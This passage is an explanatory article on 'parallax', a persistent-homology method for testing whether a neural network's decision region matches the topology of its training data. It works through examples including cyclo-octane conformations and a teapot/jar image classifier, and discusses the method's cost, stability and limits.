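1. Compute the Rips complex of X without the network, and pick out the features that appear early and last long.
2. Compute λ_lo and λ_hi for the network.
3. Check that the chosen features appear by λ_lo and fill no earlier than λ_hi.

If the first step finds no features that clearly outlast the others, the data have no shape that this method can use. If the third step fails, the network does not reflect a feature that the data have.

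The two scales require different kinds of evidence. One rejected input refutes local matching, but proving local matching requires checking every point on many segments. To show that a loop stays open in the zero-distortion complex, it's enough to find a rejected input on each edge that could help fill it. For the four corners, one run of the network that rejects the origin is enough, because both diagonals pass through that point. But the loop exists only if the network accepts every point on the four sides.

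### Estimating the distances from samples

Nobody can compute ρ_K directly without a description of K, so Smith and colleagues estimate it in two ways. The simpler algorithm runs the network on sample points along each segment, or only on the midpoint, and keeps the edge if the network accepts every point tested.

If the network rejects a sampled point, the edge must have some distortion, because the straight segment is the only shortest path between its endpoints. The segment may still leave K between samples even if the network accepts all of them. For example, suppose K excludes a disc of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0.5) instead of one at the centre. The diagonal from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) crosses the disc, but a midpoint test would keep this edge because the network accepts its midpoint, the origin. For a piecewise linear network, ExactLine could check the whole segment exactly instead of sampling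 it.

The second algorithm estimates how large the distortion is. It places a disc at the midpoint of the segment, at right angles to it, and runs the network on samples from the disc. While the network rejects every sample, the algorithm increases the disc's radius r. Any path that avoids a disc of radius r has to go around its rim, so:

ρ_K ≥ √(ρ² + r²)

In the plane, this disc is a short line across the segment. For the four corners and a hole of radius 0.5, r grows to 0.5 and the bound is √2.25 = 1.5, close to the true value of 1.504. Smith and colleagues also give r²/(2ρ) as a lower bound on the distortion, but this is slightly too high. In this example it gives 0.088, whereas the first bound guarantees only 0.086.

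Both bounds assume that the network rejects the entire disc, which sampling can't prove. The problem grows with the number of inputs, because the disc has only one dimension fewer than the input space. With 24 inputs, a path could pass through a 23-dimensional disc at a point far from every sample.

### Stability and cost

A property computed from data would be of little use if slight measurement errors changed the verdict. Smith and colleagues prove a stability theorem for the case where each data point moves along a path inside K that is shorter than κ. If X and K were matched with radii λ, δ and ω, the moved data and K are matched with:

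λ − κ, δ − κ and ω + κ

With radii of 1, 2 and 3, moving every point by less than 0.1 gives 0.9, 1.9 and 3.1.

The theorem assumes that the moved data are still locally matched up to λ − κ. This could fail if an edge that passed beside a gap now crosses it. A separate result guarantees local matching up to r/2 − κ, where balls of radius r around every data point fit inside K. For the four corners and the removed disc, r is about 0.91, so with κ = 0.1 the guarantee holds up to about 0.36. The shortest edge of the moved data has a radius of at least 0.9, so the guarantee doesn't cover any of the edges.

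The theorem also covers only moving existing points, and adding a single point can change the result completely. Suppose the whole square is accepted and we add the origin to the four corners. The origin connects to every corner at radius 0.71, so the loop fills as soon as the sides appear, and this one outlier removes it from the result.

Smith and colleagues say the checks take on the order of tN² time, where N is the number of data points and t is the time the network takes to run once. A dataset of 6,040 points has about 18 million pairs, so checking them all takes about five hours if each pair needs one run of a millisecond. Memory can be a bigger obstacle, because the Rips complex of 6,040 points can contain up to 37 billion triangles, and finding enclosed voids also requires tetrahedra. Smith and colleagues warn that their cyclo-octane examples may need 100 to 500 GB of memory.

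### An accurate network with the wrong shape

Cyclo-octane is a molecule with a ring of eight carbon atoms that can bend into many arrangements. *Implications of data topology for deep generative models* (Jin, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 6,040 arrangements, each recorded as 24 numbers, three coordinates for each carbon atom. Chemists had already worked out that the arrangements lie near a two-dimensional shape made of a sphere and a Klein bottle, a closed surface that can't fit into three dimensions without crossing itself. The Rips complex has one persistent loop and two persistent voids, which is consistent with this shape.

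Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary three-layer ReLU network to tell these arrangements from nearby background points, and within a few minutes it was almost perfectly accurate. The parallax check found no rejected edges, even among the longest, at length 3.45. As far as the Rips complex could show, the network accepted the whole *convex hull* of the data (the smallest convex set that contains them), so the loop and the voids had no counterpart in K.

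Their second model combines many small regions, each of which covers the data locally. It was locally matched for edges up to length 1.0, and all three persistent features stayed open in the zero-distortion complex. They report that 2λ_hi is about 1.25 and conclude that the model matches the data at these scales.

Chemistry offers a check that doesn't depend on topology. In real cyclo-octane, neighbouring carbon atoms are almost exactly 1.52 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Averaging two arrangements also averages their bonds. If corresponding bonds of length 1.52 point in directions that differ by an angle θ, the averaged bond has a length of:

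1.52 · cos(θ/2)

At 90 degrees, this is only 1.07. Interpolation can therefore shorten a bond but never lengthen it. Smith and colleagues measured the bonds at the midpoints of edges:

| Arrangements | Shortest bond (Å) | Longest bond (Å) | Mean (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints of edges shorter than 1.0, as the second model allows | 1.3844 | 1.5201 | 1.5059 |
| Midpoints of edges longer than 3.0, all accepted by the first network | 0.8537 | 1.5201 | 1.2876 |

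The first network is clearly faulty, whatever happens between the samples, because it accepted those midpoints. A program that used this network to approve new molecules would approve many that can't exist.

The second model does better on this measure, but still not well. Bond lengths in the dataset have a standard deviation of about 0.00004 ångströms, so the model's mean of 1.5059 is hundreds of standard deviations too short. Its worst bond is 9 per cent too short. A model can match the data at the chosen scales and still make errors smaller than those scales. The second model was also assembled from pieces that follow the data, rather than trained in the usual way. The experiment therefore shows that parallax can tell the two models apart, but not whether ordinary training can produce a network that passes.

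### A classifier that is too strict

The image example has the opposite fault. Smith and colleagues rendered 4,000 pictures of a rotated teapot and 10,000 of a "jar", the same pot without its spout and handle. They wrote a classifier by hand that accepts any image within Euclidean distance 1 of a jar picture. It makes no mistakes on the dataset.

If two jar pictures are no more than 2 apart, every blend of them is within 1 of one of the pair, so the classifier accepts it. If they are further apart, the blend has to lie near some other jar picture to be accepted. Parallax showed that local matching broke down early, with λ_lo and λ_sup almost equal and both below 2. The researchers thought many of the rejected blends looked valid, and they print six of them.

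They alone judged those images, and they built the classifier to be too strict. The example confirms that the method responds to the fault, which one could also have predicted from the classifier's rule.

### What the edges can miss

The Rips complex and the parallax complex both fill a triangle as soon as its three sides are present, without checking the interior, so K can fail even when it has the right topology.

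Suppose the data are the 63 points on a circle of radius 1, and K is a ring around the same centre. If the ring's inner radius is 0.8, the network rejects every edge with a radius of 0.60 or more, so the loop never fills in the zero-distortion complex, and K matches the data. If the inner radius is 0.4, K is still a ring with b₁ = 1, but the large triangles that fill the loop at 0.87 have sides that pass 0.5 from the centre, outside the hole. The network accepts all three sides, so the complex fills the triangle and the loop disappears, as it would if K had no hole. Parallax would then report that the network has not captured the loop in the data.

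It can also show a loop that K does not have. This happens when the four corners are at (±1, ±1, 0) in three dimensions and K is a large cube centred at the origin with a ball of radius 0.5 removed from its centre. The diagonals fail because they pass through the ball, so the loop stays open. But in K, a loop around the ball's equator can slide over the top and shrink to a point. A data point at (0, 0, 1) would correct the mistake, since the edges from it to the corners miss the ball and fill the loop as soon as the loop appears.

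Parallax can miss a gap in K entirely. If K excludes a disc of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0) in the plane, none of the six edges between the corners touches the disc, and parallax returns the same result as for the whole square. More data points can correct the errors with the ball and the small disc, because they add edges that pass through more of K, but they can't correct the error with the ring of inner radius 0.4, because the large triangles would remain and still close the loop. Smith and colleagues say they don't know whether real datasets are dense enough to have a shape worth comparing, and they propose testing this on networks that already work well in practice.

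### Choices that remain with the user

Parallax takes the number of holes from the data, but the user chooses the distance measure. If someone records the second coordinate of the four corners in a unit ten times smaller, the points become (±1, ±10). The loop then appears at 10 and fills at 10.05, so it hardly persists. The user can also apply the method to hidden-layer values instead of the raw inputs, and the data may have a different shape there.

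Someone also has to decide which features count as persistent and whether they belong to the task. If valid inputs exist near the origin but nobody collected any, the network that rejects the disc will pass the check, while the better network, which accepts the whole square, will fail.

A more basic disagreement is whether a network should match the data's shape at all. *Persistence-based topological optimization* (2026) describes a training penalty by Chen and colleagues that favours decision boundaries with as few pieces and holes as possible, to reduce overfitting. For the four corners, that penalty would push the network to accept the disc. Smith and colleagues propose a penalty that preserves the data's small-scale features and rewards persistent ones for staying open longer, but they had not implemented it when they published.

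Ramamurthy and colleagues' experiments bear on this disagreement. They also qualify the claim by Smith and colleagues that, to their knowledge, nobody had used topology to state a desired geometric relationship directly between datasets and the models trained on them. Five years earlier, Ramamurthy and colleagues had used the total complexity of the decision boundary to choose among networks that were already trained. For a new dataset of handwritten 0s and 4s, with a complexity of 479, three of the candidates did as follows:

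| Network trained to distinguish | Complexity | Accuracy on 0s and 4s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 479 | 99.95% |
| 0 and 9 | 525 | 96.08% |
| 0 and 5 | 1,058 | 63.41% |

Handwritten 9s often look like 4s, which may explain the second row better than topology does. Across 45 pairs of classes in each of three image datasets, the five networks closest in complexity to the data did better on average than the five furthest away. But among networks simpler than the data, closeness made no significant difference for MNIST, and the simplest networks did slightly better for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. These results suggest that a boundary can be too complicated, but give little support to the idea that it can be too simple. However, they compare one total per network, while parallax compares individual features.

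For networks that generate data, one can compare shapes more directly by sampling their outputs and computing persistent homology on the samples. Jin and colleagues, three of whom also worked on parallax, did this with pictures of an ellipse that turns while its centre moves around a circle. The set of pictures forms a hollow doughnut, with two loops and a void. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, reproduced all three features. A VAE clearly reproduced only one loop and placed some of its samples in the hole, where the ellipses lost their shape. The checks described earlier that use a VAE to represent realistic inputs could have the same problem. The VAE still came closer to the data than the diffusion model did when measured by the average distance between matched real and generated images (2.26 against 2.65), so a model can fit the data well overall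 and still get its shape wrong.

Smith and colleagues presented parallax at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Literature searches up to October 2026 found no independent test or later application of it, although they did not cover every paper that cites it. The published evidence comes from Smith and colleagues' own examples, and only one of these, the first cyclo-octane model, is an ordinary neural network trained on real data.
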